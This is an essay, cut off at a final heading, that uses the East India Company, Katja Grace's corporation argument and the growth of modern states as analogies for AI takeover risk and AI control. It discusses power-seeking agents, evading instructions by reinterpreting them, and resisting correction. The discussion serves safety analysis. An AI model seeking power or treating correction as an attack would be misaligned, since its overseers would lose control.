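Unlike Cortés and Pizarro, who set out to get rich by conquest, the merchants who founded the English East India Company in 1600 wanted to buy pepper. For a century and a half their company mostly traded from the coast, but by 1803 it ruled much of India. Its history is relevant to AI partly because it gained powers its founders hadn't planned. It was also a corporation, and some sceptics ask why corporations haven't already destroyed humanity if powerful agents with imperfect goals are so dangerous.

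### From spices to taxes

*The Anarchy* (Dalrymple, 2019) describes how London merchants met in September 1599, after a Dutch fleet had come home from Indonesia with a 400% profit. The merchants had raised £30,133, a little over £3 million today. Their company sold shares to investors who took no part in running it, and it outlived them all. The royal charter of 31 December 1600 gave the company's 218 members a 15-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan.

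The charter also allowed the Company to make laws and wage war. Later charters let it raise its own troops, govern Bombay and mint money. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) explains that European rulers gave such powers to companies because they wanted distant trade and conquest without paying for or running them.

Historians disagree about when the Company started to act like a state. In *The Company-State*, Stern (2011) argues that it did so long before the mid-eighteenth century, by collecting taxes, founding settlements and fighting wars. In 1689 its directors wrote that more revenue "must make us a nation in India". But the Company was then losing a war against the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, who ruled most of India, and it had to pay a fine and ask for his pardon before it could trade again.

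Mughal power declined after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and the governors of Bengal, called nawabs, became rulers in all but name. In 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daula captured Calcutta, the Company's base in Bengal. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it in January 1757. The plan to depose the nawab came largely from Bengal's own bankers. They thought he threatened their income from trade and sought the Company's troops to help remove him, according to a passage from Dalrymple's book in Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020).

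In June 1757 Clive led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against the nawab's army at Plassey. The nawab's army was many times larger, but one of its generals, Mir Jafar, had joined the plot and held his men back. The LSE Review of Books (2020) attributes the victory mainly to this betrayal rather than to European weapons. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid his debts, giving the Company and its staff about £1.24 million, including at least £170,000 for Clive, according to an extract from Dalrymple's book in Scroll.in.

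The money paid for more soldiers. The Company had 2,900 Indian soldiers in Bengal after Plassey and 50,000 a few years later, according to Business Standard. In 1764 it defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it could now tax 10 million people. In the first half of the century, the Company had shipped about £6 million of silver to India to pay for goods. After Plassey it sent very little, because Bengal's taxes paid for the goods. They also paid for the army, which went on to conquer more people the Company could tax.

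The Lowy Institute reports that by 1803 the Company's army had nearly 200,000 men, twice as many as the British army, though there were never more than 2,000 British traders in India in this period. Indians did most of the Company's fighting, lent it money and staffed much of its administration. Like the Tlaxcalans in Mexico, Bengal's bankers had hired a foreign force to remove a ruler they disliked and ended up under its rule.

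The Company's rise supports one step in the basic argument that AI could take over, the claim that an agent may seek power as a means to some other goal. In 1765 Clive told the Company that if it wanted riches and stability, it would have to become the nawab in fact, if not in name. But the Company had wanted riches since 1600. It took over Bengal only when the Mughals could no longer stop it and influential people in Bengal invited it in, so its desire for riches alone did not lead to conquest.

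### Orders that took ten months

People who act on your behalf may pursue their own aims instead of yours. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and the Company had several layers of it. Parliament and the Crown relied on the directors in London, who relied on officials in India, who relied on Indian soldiers and bankers. Shareholders wanted dividends, while many officials wanted to make a fortune quickly and go home before the climate killed them.

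A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for officials there to start a war and make peace before the directors heard of it. The directors could dismiss people, and in 1732 they dismissed the entire council that ran their affairs in Bengal, but any replacements would be just as far away.

Success also made officials hard to remove. In 1782 Parliament wanted Warren Hastings, the governor-general, recalled for what it considered the unlawful imprisonment of an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but reversed the decision in October, because Hastings was by then doing better in a war the Company had nearly lost, and they thought it a bad time to weaken his authority.

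Hastings also got around his instructions by reinterpreting them. The directors had told him not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. When he interfered in Delhi in 1784, he argued that the Mughal emperor no longer counted as one, because a power had to be permanent and the emperor's was only "a splendid bubble". AI developers worry about systems that follow the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose, as Hastings did without openly rebelling.

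Modern communications remove the ten-month delay, and developers can inspect an AI system far more closely than the directors could inspect Hastings. But effective oversight depends on how much an agent can do between checks, and a very fast system might do a great deal even if it were checked daily.

Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. The Company first defended its powers as privileges that the Crown and Parliament had granted. After it conquered Bengal, its directors increasingly claimed these powers as the Company's own rights. In 1773 they fought hardest to keep the right to appoint officials in India. Stern's account suggests that the Company wanted to hold power in its own right even before the conquest. On either account, the Company became harder to correct as it grew stronger, because it came to see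 correction as an attack on its rights.

### How Parliament took control

Parliament first took a share of the proceeds. After an inquiry in 1767, the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. A famine in Bengal in 1769–70 killed between one million and ten million people. The Company did not cause the drought, but it kept collecting taxes and did little to help. Corruption, wars and the loss of tea sales in America then put the Company in financial trouble. In 1772 it needed a bailout of £1.5 million, and Parliament attached conditions to the money.

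| Year | What Parliament did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Created the post of governor-general to oversee the Company's territories | Hastings, the first to hold it, fought wars on his own authority |
| 1784 | Set up a board of six commissioners to supervise the Company and forbade schemes of conquest | The Company captured Delhi in 1803 |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India | It kept its territory and the trade with China |
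| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade | It went on governing India |
| 1858 | Transferred India to the Crown | The Company lost its last important function, and dissolved in 1874 |

Parliament passed the first Act 16 years after Plassey, and Company rule ended 101 years after the battle. Parliament's clearest order was the ban on conquest, but the Company made some of its largest conquests after it. The board in London did not always object, since ministers often came to see the new territory as an asset.

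Parliament was also slow because it was not independent of the Company. Its members had friends and money in the Company, and the government had come to expect payments from it. In 1773 the House of Commons cleared Clive of the charges against him. The House of Lords tried Hastings from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him, though the trial established that the Company had to answer to Parliament for its conduct in India.

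The people of Bengal suffered most from this delay. They had no vote in Parliament and no shares in the Company. Parliament passed the first Act after the Company ran out of money, which threatened people in Britain; the famine alone had not led it to do so. Control then passed from a British company to the British government, and Indians did not recover it until 1947.

Britain therefore recovered control, but Bengal did not. Parliament eventually reined in a company that had got out of hand, while people of the region where the Company took power in 1757 did not regain it for 190 years. Similarly, a government might regain control of an AI company or a misbehaving system and still leave the people that company or system had harmed no better off. With a misaligned superintelligence, there might be nobody able to regain control as Parliament did.

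### Chiang and Alexander on capitalism and AI

No corporation today has an army like the Company's, but many people worry about corporate power for similar reasons. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang applied this worry to the debate about AI. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is asked to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology executives found this plausible because their own companies already pursued growth with little thought for the damage, so they imagined superintelligence as capitalism without limits.

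Chiang also found it odd that a machine could be clever enough to solve any problem but never ask whether its goal was a good idea. He called the ability to question one's own goals insight. He argued that corporations lack it because markets don't reward executives for using it. He worried much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence, and he wanted companies to reconsider their priorities.

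The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and superintelligent AI systems are alike, since both would pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he could not see how the similarity made AI safer. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible.

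Alexander also objected to explaining a belief by the psychology of those who hold it. Some Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, but neither fact is evidence about the climate. He also traced the worry about AI to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley, and said technology billionaires took it up later.

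Alexander is right on the main point, that executives' fear of AI could be justified even if they fear it because it reminds them of their own companies. Several of his readers replied that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, and much of the essay does read that way. But Chiang also says that the fears don't reflect a real threat, and to support that claim he needs an argument about AI systems rather than about the people who fear them.

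Chiang comes closest to an argument with his point about insight, but his own example counts against it. As Alexander notes, Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand that nobody wanted a planet of strawberries and still have no reason to stop. Chiang's comparison is more useful as a warning about who will build AI. A company under pressure to grow may release a system before it knows whether the system is safe.

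### Grace's substitution

Katja Grace uses corporations for a more careful argument. In the same essay where she disputes the role of intelligence in human success, she writes out the basic case for existential risk from AI and then replaces "AI" with "corporation". The resulting argument is roughly as follows.

| Step | The case about AI | The same case about corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | People will build goal-directed AI systems, because such systems are useful | People set up goal-directed corporations, because such corporations are useful |
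| Conflict | Nobody knows how to give a system exactly human goals, and a goal such as maximising revenue could be useful at first and disastrous later | Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly human goals, and many corporations do try to maximise revenue |
| Power | Systems much more capable than any person will take control of the future, suddenly or by degrees | Corporations are much more capable than any person, so they will take control of the future, suddenly or by degrees |

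A few details of the argument about AI don't apply to corporations, such as the claim that training a machine-learning system may produce goals that nobody intended, but Grace doesn't think these details are essential. Corporations plan, seek power and do things that no individual could do, and their goals differ from those of the public. Yet people generally regard the results as problems to manage, and few expect corporations to end humanity. If the reasoning is sound for AI, it should also be sound for corporations, so the argument about AI must be incomplete.

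The second step is the weakest in the corporate version. The conclusion follows only if the goals are so bad that achieving them would leave the world about as worthless as an empty universe. But corporate goals overlap enough with what people want that many people are glad corporations exist, and Grace suggests that the goals of AI systems might overlap with human goals in the same way. A worried reader could answer that much of the overlap exists because corporations depend on people. A firm that needs customers, workers and permission to operate has to offer something in return. The East India Company had to sell tea that people in Britain were willing to buy, but it could tax people in Bengal without their consent.

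### Three possible differences

Grace lists three reasons why corporations might be safe when AI systems are not: they consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent; they are not intelligent enough; and they are not coherent enough, meaning that their parts do not work consistently towards one goal. She argues that anyone who relies on these reasons has to add them to the argument and show that AI systems really will differ from corporations in those respects. She does not claim that the reasons fail.

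The first reason is only partly convincing. A corporation's managers and workers need food, air and a society to spend their wages in, so hardly any of them would help it exterminate humanity. This is a strong safeguard against the worst outcome. But the East India Company was also made up of humans, and that did not protect outsiders. Its members restrained it most when their own interests were at stake. In 1857 tens of thousands of its Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces crushed the revolt, but it ended the Company's rule. An organisation whose work was done by AI systems would have far fewer people able to refuse an order.

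As for intelligence, a corporation can do more than an individual mainly because it has many people, none of whom thinks much better than a clever person outside it. Its rivals and regulators can hire similar people. A superintelligence would, by definition, think better than anyone its opponents could hire. The Company's records also give some support to the third reason. Its officials traded on their own account and took presents from Indian rulers, so some of the wealth it extracted never reached its shareholders. This made the Company less effective at serving its owners, but it did not make it gentler. Whether AI systems would be more coherent is a large, separate question.

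AI safety researchers who replied to Grace in October 2022 argued more directly that AI systems might become more powerful than humanity, while corporations have no clear way to do so. A corporation includes only a small part of the human population. It could still be dangerous if its members worked together extremely well, but they only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. The researchers accepted that economic competition could lead to very bad results in the long run, but they expected this to happen much more slowly than progress in AI.

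They also changed the basic case so that it no longer depended on a system slightly more capable than a person. They argued that people will want AI systems to do harder and harder things, and will therefore keep building stronger ones until some can overpower humanity. Grace's substitution had shown that the argument lacked this premise, which nobody would assert of corporations.

The Company's history partly supports this reply, since the Company never became stronger than Britain, let alone humanity. But its small membership limited it less than the reply suggests, because it could hire people. With 2,000 British traders and a great many Indian employees, it came to rule what Srivastava describes as one-fifth of the world. An AI system with money could also hire people.

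One reader objected that the power needed to overcome humanity rises as people become more powerful. Soldiers with modern weapons are far deadlier than soldiers with swords, but no single soldier can take over even a small city, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Many coups fail because they require many soldiers to trust one another. Similarly, people may get better at controlling AI systems with experience, and may use some systems to watch others. The researchers agreed that this was important, but doubted that human skill at control would improve as fast as AI. The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems would cooperate with one another against people, which corporations rarely do because they compete for the same customers.

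### How much the substitution refutes

Grace's argument works well against the sweeping claim that any capable agent with imperfect goals will almost certainly destroy humanity. Suppose each large corporation had even a one in a thousand chance of doing so. The chance that humanity would survive 5,000 such corporations is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. These figures are invented, and any living observer would find that humanity had survived. But if the claim were true, some corporations should at least have come close to ending humanity, and none has.

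The record of corporations is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that catastrophe becomes likely once an agent can defeat everyone who might resist it. No corporation has reached that point, so we would expect the same harmless record whether the claim was true or false, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The record therefore can't show that a superintelligence capable of defeating all resistance would be safe.

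The substitution adds a condition to the case for worry, and with it more uncertainty. Someone might be 90% sure of doom on the original argument but think there is only a 50% chance that AI systems will ever outmatch all the people, institutions and other AI systems opposing them. If they see no other route to disaster, they should lower their estimate to about 45%, which is still an enormous risk. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but says she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

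### Nature or stronger states

Corporations may have been harmless to humanity because of their nature or because states kept them in check. The first explanation would be somewhat reassuring about other artificial agents with imperfect goals, but the second would be reassuring only while someone stronger is in charge of them.

The East India Company behaved very differently depending on the strength of the other side. It begged Aurangzeb for pardon, and two generations later it chose the nawabs of Bengal. While it was taxing millions of Indians by force, it petitioned Parliament politely and paid what it had agreed to pay for as long as it could. Its legal form, owners and pursuit of profit stayed much the same throughout.

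The Levant Company, which traded with the Ottoman empire, had similar investors to the East India Company and the same desire for profit. Its members made up a quarter of the East India Company's first subscribers and nearly half of its first directors. But the Ottoman state was strong enough to confine it to trade, and the company lasted until 1825 without ever governing a province.

Moral outrage in Parliament could have achieved little against the Company's abuses if the Company had not needed Parliament's money and its directors had not lived within reach of British courts. Some members were sincerely outraged, above all Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of Hastings. *A Licence to Print Money* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019) mentions the long-standing view, held by some older historians, that the "conscious will of England expressed in Parliament" ended the abuses. Raianu (2025), reviewing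 later work by Stern, describes an increasingly centralised national state taking over the empire in the early nineteenth century. As the British state grew stronger, it had less need for company rule and less reason to tolerate it.

Modern corporations also depend on states, which register them, enforce their contracts and can break them up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining for about three decades. Corporations often win favourable laws by lobbying, but they need a government to pass and enforce those laws.

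The nature of corporations mattered in one respect, since the Company, like the conquistadors, needed living workers and taxpayers. But the famine shows how little this protected its subjects.

So corporations seem to have stayed safe more because stronger states restrained them than because of anything about corporations themselves. Governments can restrain AI companies in the same way today, and could restrain AI systems for as long as those systems depend on data centres and power supplies that governments can reach. They could not restrain a superintelligence that outmatched them, so some people think governments are a better comparison than corporations, because governments have no stronger body above them.

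## The growth of the modern state

Most of the growth of governments happened within the past 150 years. People therefore have some experience of living with an agent that became far more powerful than any individual, without anyone planning it. They disagree about how much control they kept.

### Spending, soldiers and officials

Economists usually measure the size of a government by its spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *The Size of Government* (Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi, 2020) compiles these shares for today's rich countries. The average in the last row covers more countries than the six shown.

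| Spending as % of GDP | About 1870 | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.6 | 17.0 | 27.6 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.3 | 56.5 |
| Germany | 10.0 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 46.9 | 43.9 |
| Japan | 8.8 | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Sweden | 5.7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 49.1 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 47.6 | 41.1 |
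| United States | 7.3 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| Average | 11.1 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

The early figures depend on which levels of government they include. Our World in Data's *Government spending as share of GDP* (2026) notes that some of its figures cover only central government. That probably explains why Our World in Data elsewhere puts American government spending below 2% of national income until 1916, a period when states and cities did most of the governing.

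Armies grew much earlier than budgets. France had roughly 18,000 soldiers in 1500, 80,000 in 1600 and 400,000 in 1700. In 1980 it had about half a million, although its population had more than doubled since 1700. Bureaucracies grew later. In 1871 the US federal government employed about 51,000 civilians, or one for every 800 inhabitants, and most of them worked in the Post Office. By 1950 it employed almost two million, or one for every 80.

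### War, crises and public services

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew out of war. Rulers wanted to beat their rivals, but armies cost more than a king's own estates could yield, so rulers set up offices to collect taxes and protected merchants who could lend them money. The tax offices outlasted each war and helped pay for the next. Tilly stressed that the rulers never intended to create national states. He also placed banditry, piracy, gang rivalry, policing and war on a single continuum.

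Scholars often shorten this to "more war, more state", which a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls a misreading of Tilly's later work. Another post on the blog argues that Tilly overrated the power of early modern rulers to coerce people. Many of these rulers had to bargain with nobles and towns that had their own soldiers.

War also explains some of the jumps in the table. The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed in 1961 that voters tolerate taxes only up to a certain level, and that a war raises that level. When the war ends, voters are used to paying more, so the government can spend the money on something else. Tanzi and Schuknecht (1996) describe this happening in Europe in the 1920s, when the higher taxes went mostly to civilian programmes. Robert Higgs, in *Government Growth*, calls it a ratchet effect and adds that crises leave behind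 laws and beliefs as well as taxes. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, and many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had changed their minds by 1945.

The First World War offers a rough test of whether war makes governments grow. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending as a share of GDP more than doubled in Britain, which fought, and barely changed in Sweden, which stayed neutral. But wartime increases did not always last. American spending rose from 10.5% of GDP in 1941 to 44.1% in 1945, then fell to 12.2% in 1948, according to Our World in Data, so about 95% of the increase disappeared within three years. And Sweden, which has not fought a war since 1814, had the largest government in the table by 1980. War seems to explain the timing of some governments' growth better than their eventual size.

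The fastest growth came in peacetime. Average spending rose by 15 percentage points between 1960 and 1980, mostly to pay for pensions, health care and schools. The German economist Adolph Wagner had predicted in the nineteenth century that people would want more from government as they grew richer. Gallegati and Tamberi describe how demand shifts from defence and order to education, health and social security as countries develop. Public services also tend to become relatively expensive, because teachers cannot double their class sizes every few decades the way factories double their output. A book review from the Independent Institute reports that these two effects together explain less than half of the rise in spending. Higgs points to changes that made taxes easier to collect, since a factory worker's wages appear in the employer's accounts while a farmer who eats his own crops leaves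 no record of his income.

Since 1980, average government spending has hardly changed as a share of GDP. Sweden cut its spending from 60% of GDP to 49%, and Britain and several other countries also made cuts. So states largely stopped expanding even though they were powerful enough to continue.

### Whether citizens lost control

In most of these countries, citizens gained more say as governments grew, which is the opposite of what one would expect if power had passed from citizens to the state. About a third of British men could vote in 1870, and no women could. By 1928 every adult could, and the government's share of the economy had more than doubled. New voters wanted pensions and schools, and parties that promised them won elections. Afonso and colleagues found that social spending grew from under 1% of GDP to almost a quarter, and now makes up more than half of all public spending in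 rich countries. Much of this is money that governments take from some citizens and give to others, who decide for themselves how to spend it.

A comparison between countries suggests that government spending is a poor measure of how far a state dominates its people. The governments of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden spend around half of GDP, while those of China and Russia, whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, spend between 30% and 40%.

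The spread of the vote doesn't settle the matter, because a capacity that citizens accept under one government remains available to the next. Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope, meaning the number of matters it tries to control, and from its power to apply force effectively. A census, an income tax or a system of identity cards costs little but greatly increases what officials can do to someone. In 1940 the Netherlands had one of the most thorough population registers in Europe, which the Dutch had built to run an orderly country and which recorded people's religion. German occupiers used it to find Jews, and killed about three-quarters of the 140,000 who lived there, though historians also cite other reasons for the high death rate.

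### How rulers came to be constrained

Subjects first gained regular power over their rulers because the rulers needed taxes. In 1629 Charles I of England stopped calling Parliament, whose consent he needed for most new taxes. He ruled without it for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him short of money. The members he then summoned demanded limits on his power, and after a civil war his opponents tried and beheaded him. In 1689 the Bill of Rights forbade the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent.

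Parliament's limits on the government made the British state stronger. Lenders had more reason to expect repayment from a government that answered to Parliament, and the interest it paid on long-term loans fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% by the 1730s. The government could then afford larger wars. A ruler who accepted limits got more money in return, which helps to explain how the power of states and the constraints on them could grow together.

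Military service gave poorer people similar bargaining power with their rulers. Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* recalls Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships became indispensable to the city. Rulers who don't need their subjects' money or labour have less reason to bargain with them.

Other constraints work inside the government. James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Because he did not expect officials to be virtuous, he wanted each branch of government to have the means and a selfish reason to resist the others. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so. Although Truman commanded more than three million troops and the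 court had none, he returned the mills at once.

Courts often fail to restrain governments under greater pressure. During the Second World War the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and confined them in camps. Most were American citizens, and the Supreme Court upheld the removals in 1944. Higgs thinks that, over the long run, the constitutional limits on the government's role in the economy have more or less disappeared because most people stopped believing in them. Truman gave back the steel mills partly because the public, Congress and his own officials expected a president to obey the court.

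### The race between state and society

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson try to explain why some strong states remain under control. They compare the power of a state with that of its society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and refuse. A state much stronger than its society becomes despotic, while a much weaker one never becomes effective. The narrow corridor lies between these outcomes, and in it the state and society each have to keep growing stronger to match the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

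Their mathematical version of the argument depends on incentives. The state and society contest who gets what, and the stronger side usually wins, though luck also matters. Suppose luck shifts the result by about ten points of strength either way (a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten). If the two sides are level, one extra point raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, so both have good reason to invest in strength. For a side that is 30 points behind, an extra point raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.19%, so it may as well give up, and the gap then becomes permanent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sudden lead could be more dangerous than a large state that grew slowly while its citizens organised.

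Acemoglu and Robinson use the theory to correct Tilly. Prussia and Switzerland both built up their states under the threat of war. Prussia became a military despotism, while the Swiss cantons, where peasants and townspeople were already well organised, formed a federation that never had a king. The theory's weakness is that there is no agreed measure of a society's power. Historians can easily place a country inside the corridor once they know it stayed free, but it is much harder to tell which countries are about to leave.

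### The state as an artificial agent

The idea that people have already built something superhuman goes back to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), written just after the English Civil War, he described the state as an "Artificiall Man" that people build for their own protection and that is stronger than a natural man. He compared it to a watch driven by springs and wheels.

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, builds a theory of AI on this image. He argues that modern states and corporations are machines made of human parts. People created them to make themselves safer and richer, and they work almost regardless of who is running them. Unlike ancient Rome, they can be copied, which is how Denmark and South Korea both became prosperous despite having little else in common. Over the past two centuries they helped to more than double life expectancy.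 Runciman calls this transformation the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for a coming moment when machines transform human life. He adds that if war or environmental collapse ends the world, states and corporations will have caused it.

Runciman denies that the state is a superintelligence. Hobbes thought that people were usually stupider in groups than alone, and he wanted a machine that would keep working with a fool in charge. The state is distinctive because it can act on a scale no person can. The historian of science George Dyson reads Hobbes differently, as imagining something closer to a distributed brain. The economist Glen Weyl goes further, holding that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the collective systems that people form, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

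How reassuring the history of states is depends on whether Weyl or Runciman is right. If a state is only stronger than its citizens, its history shows that people can control something stronger than themselves, but we can learn little from it about controlling something that outthinks them. Weyl has a point about breadth, since some 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme and no individual could have understood all of it. But each idea in it came from a human mind, and other people could check it. A state's opponents, like a corporation's, can also find advisers as clever as its own. Runciman's narrower description therefore seems better, and states fall well short of superintelligence.

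### Checks, balances and legitimacy

Elsner, in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024), thinks the comparison is closer than this if superintelligence arrives as many cooperating systems rather than one mind. A state likewise combines many different intelligences to do what none could do alone. Elsner argues that states already exhibit the problems that worry writers on AI, who tend to treat superintelligence as unprecedented and reason about its behaviour from first principles. For example, officials pursue their own aims instead of the public's, and states with very different ideologies all seek money, territory and weapons.

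If so, political philosophy may contain some of the remedies. One of the two that Elsner draws on, checks and balances, would divide a task among AI systems that have reasons to stop one another, just as Madison hoped officials would restrain each other. TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024) attributes a similar conclusion to Runciman, who wants people to adapt to AI the checks they developed for governments and corporations.

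The other remedy is legitimacy, as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt understood it. She distinguished power, which arises when people act together, from violence, which relies on weapons. A government that has lost its citizens' support may still have every tank in the country, but it needs people to drive them. Public Seminar's *Recognizing Authority, Acknowledging Power* (2018) explains that revolutionaries cannot outfight a state, and that regimes fall when the people holding the weapons stop obeying. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators. The next morning they mutinied, and other regiments joined them. The tsar abdicated three days later.

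Soldiers do not always refuse orders, and a government may need only some of them to obey. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. His superiors replaced him, his army took part in the attack, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

Arendt thought only perfectly obedient "robot soldiers" could free rulers from depending on their citizens' obedience (Champlin, 2011, *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*). In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she cited a prediction that such soldiers would replace human ones within a very few years. The date was wrong, but Elsner similarly worries that computing in general could reduce the number of people who must agree before a state acts. Competition between states would then encourage them to build systems that weaken this constraint. It would also be hard to establish the legitimacy of an AI system that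 governed people directly, because liberal theories require citizens to be able to follow the reasons behind a decision (*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, 2026).

### Control through rival powers

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has said that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, considers this arguably wrong. Nation states pool the knowledge and skills of millions of people, so they can do things no individual can, and they could cause enormous damage. Yet people have mostly managed to direct them to human benefit.

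According to Bowkis, a small number of people can control one powerful body by influencing another to reward or punish it, as when states impose sanctions on an aggressor or the European Union passes laws against misinformation on social media. He suggests controlling AI in the same way, for instance through debate, in which two equally capable systems argue before a human judge. Debate depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend, and Bowkis grants that people may not be able to judge a debate between very capable systems.

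The example of the state only partly answers Hinton, because he was talking about intelligence, and states are not clearly more intelligent than the people who run them. But it does refute the simpler claim that nobody can control a far more capable agent.

The method has a mixed record even among states. The best-known study of economic sanctions, by researchers at the Peterson Institute in Washington, judged about a third of some 200 cases at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted five. Sometimes only war has been enough. Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament passed a law allowing him to legislate without it. Germans regained control of their government only after the armies of several other great powers defeated his regime, twelve years later and after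 tens of millions of deaths.

Powerful agents may also gain more by cooperating with one another. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* mentions the Scramble for Africa, in which rival European states divided the continent by negotiation. Their rivalry did little for Africans, who could not vote in Paris or London and were not represented at the Berlin conference of 1884–85, where diplomats agreed the rules. If AI systems restrained one another in the same way, people would be safe only if at least one of the stronger parties had a lasting reason to take their side.

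### Mass killing by governments

Anyone who cites states as an example of successful control has to account for the number of people states have killed. The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word democide for murder by government, and estimated in 1994 that governments had killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million. Much of the increase came from his decision to count China's famine of 1958–62 as murder, and from a higher estimate for colonial rule.

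Many historians reject these totals. Rummel gathered published estimates of varying quality and worked from the range between the highest and lowest, so poor sources could pull his figures upwards. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on research in archives that opened after the Soviet collapse, estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps are included.

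Famine deaths are particularly hard to count. Demographers estimate how many people would have died without the famine and subtract that from the number who did die. In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll by 2.6 million over four years. Published estimates for China's famine run from about 15 million to 55 million. Historians also disagree about intent. Officials seized grain to meet targets based on fictitious harvests, and Mao kept the policy going after he received reports of starvation, but he was not trying to starve the country.

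Even the lowest credible death tolls are in the tens of millions, so disputes over the figures matter more for assigning blame than for judging whether states can do catastrophic harm. None of these disasters came close to ending humanity. The Second World War, the deadliest of them, killed about 3% of the people then alive.

Rummel's finding about which governments kill has held up better than his totals. He concluded that the more power a regime has over its people, the more of them it murders, and that democracies rarely murder their own citizens. Similarly, the economist Amartya Sen said that famine had never occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943 under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. Constraints on rulers therefore seem to save a great many lives, although they often don't protect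 people in other countries. In March 1945, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, even though the United States had free elections and independent courts.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons come closer to the risk people fear from AI, because a mistake could kill hundreds of millions in a day. The world's governments had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and still have about 12,000, nearly 90% of them American or Russian. Hardly any citizens want a nuclear war, but governments built the arsenals because each feared being without them if a rival had them. Arendt said that no political goal could justify using weapons this destructive, and that the aim had become deterrence rather than victory.

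The use of nuclear weapons has sometimes depended on one person's judgment. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. An American president can order a nuclear launch without the consent of Congress, the courts or anyone else, so the usual checks on government are weakest for the decision that could do the most harm.

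No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Optimists can cite this record, but it is consistent with a wide range of risks. Two rival states have had the bomb since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since then, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 46%. If the yearly risk had been 0.1%, the chance would have been about 93%. Avoiding war was therefore about twice as likely under the lower risk, which should make a reader only moderately more confident in that figure. Nuclear war would also be less final than a takeover, since most researchers expect that some people would survive it.

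### Governments as the fairer comparison

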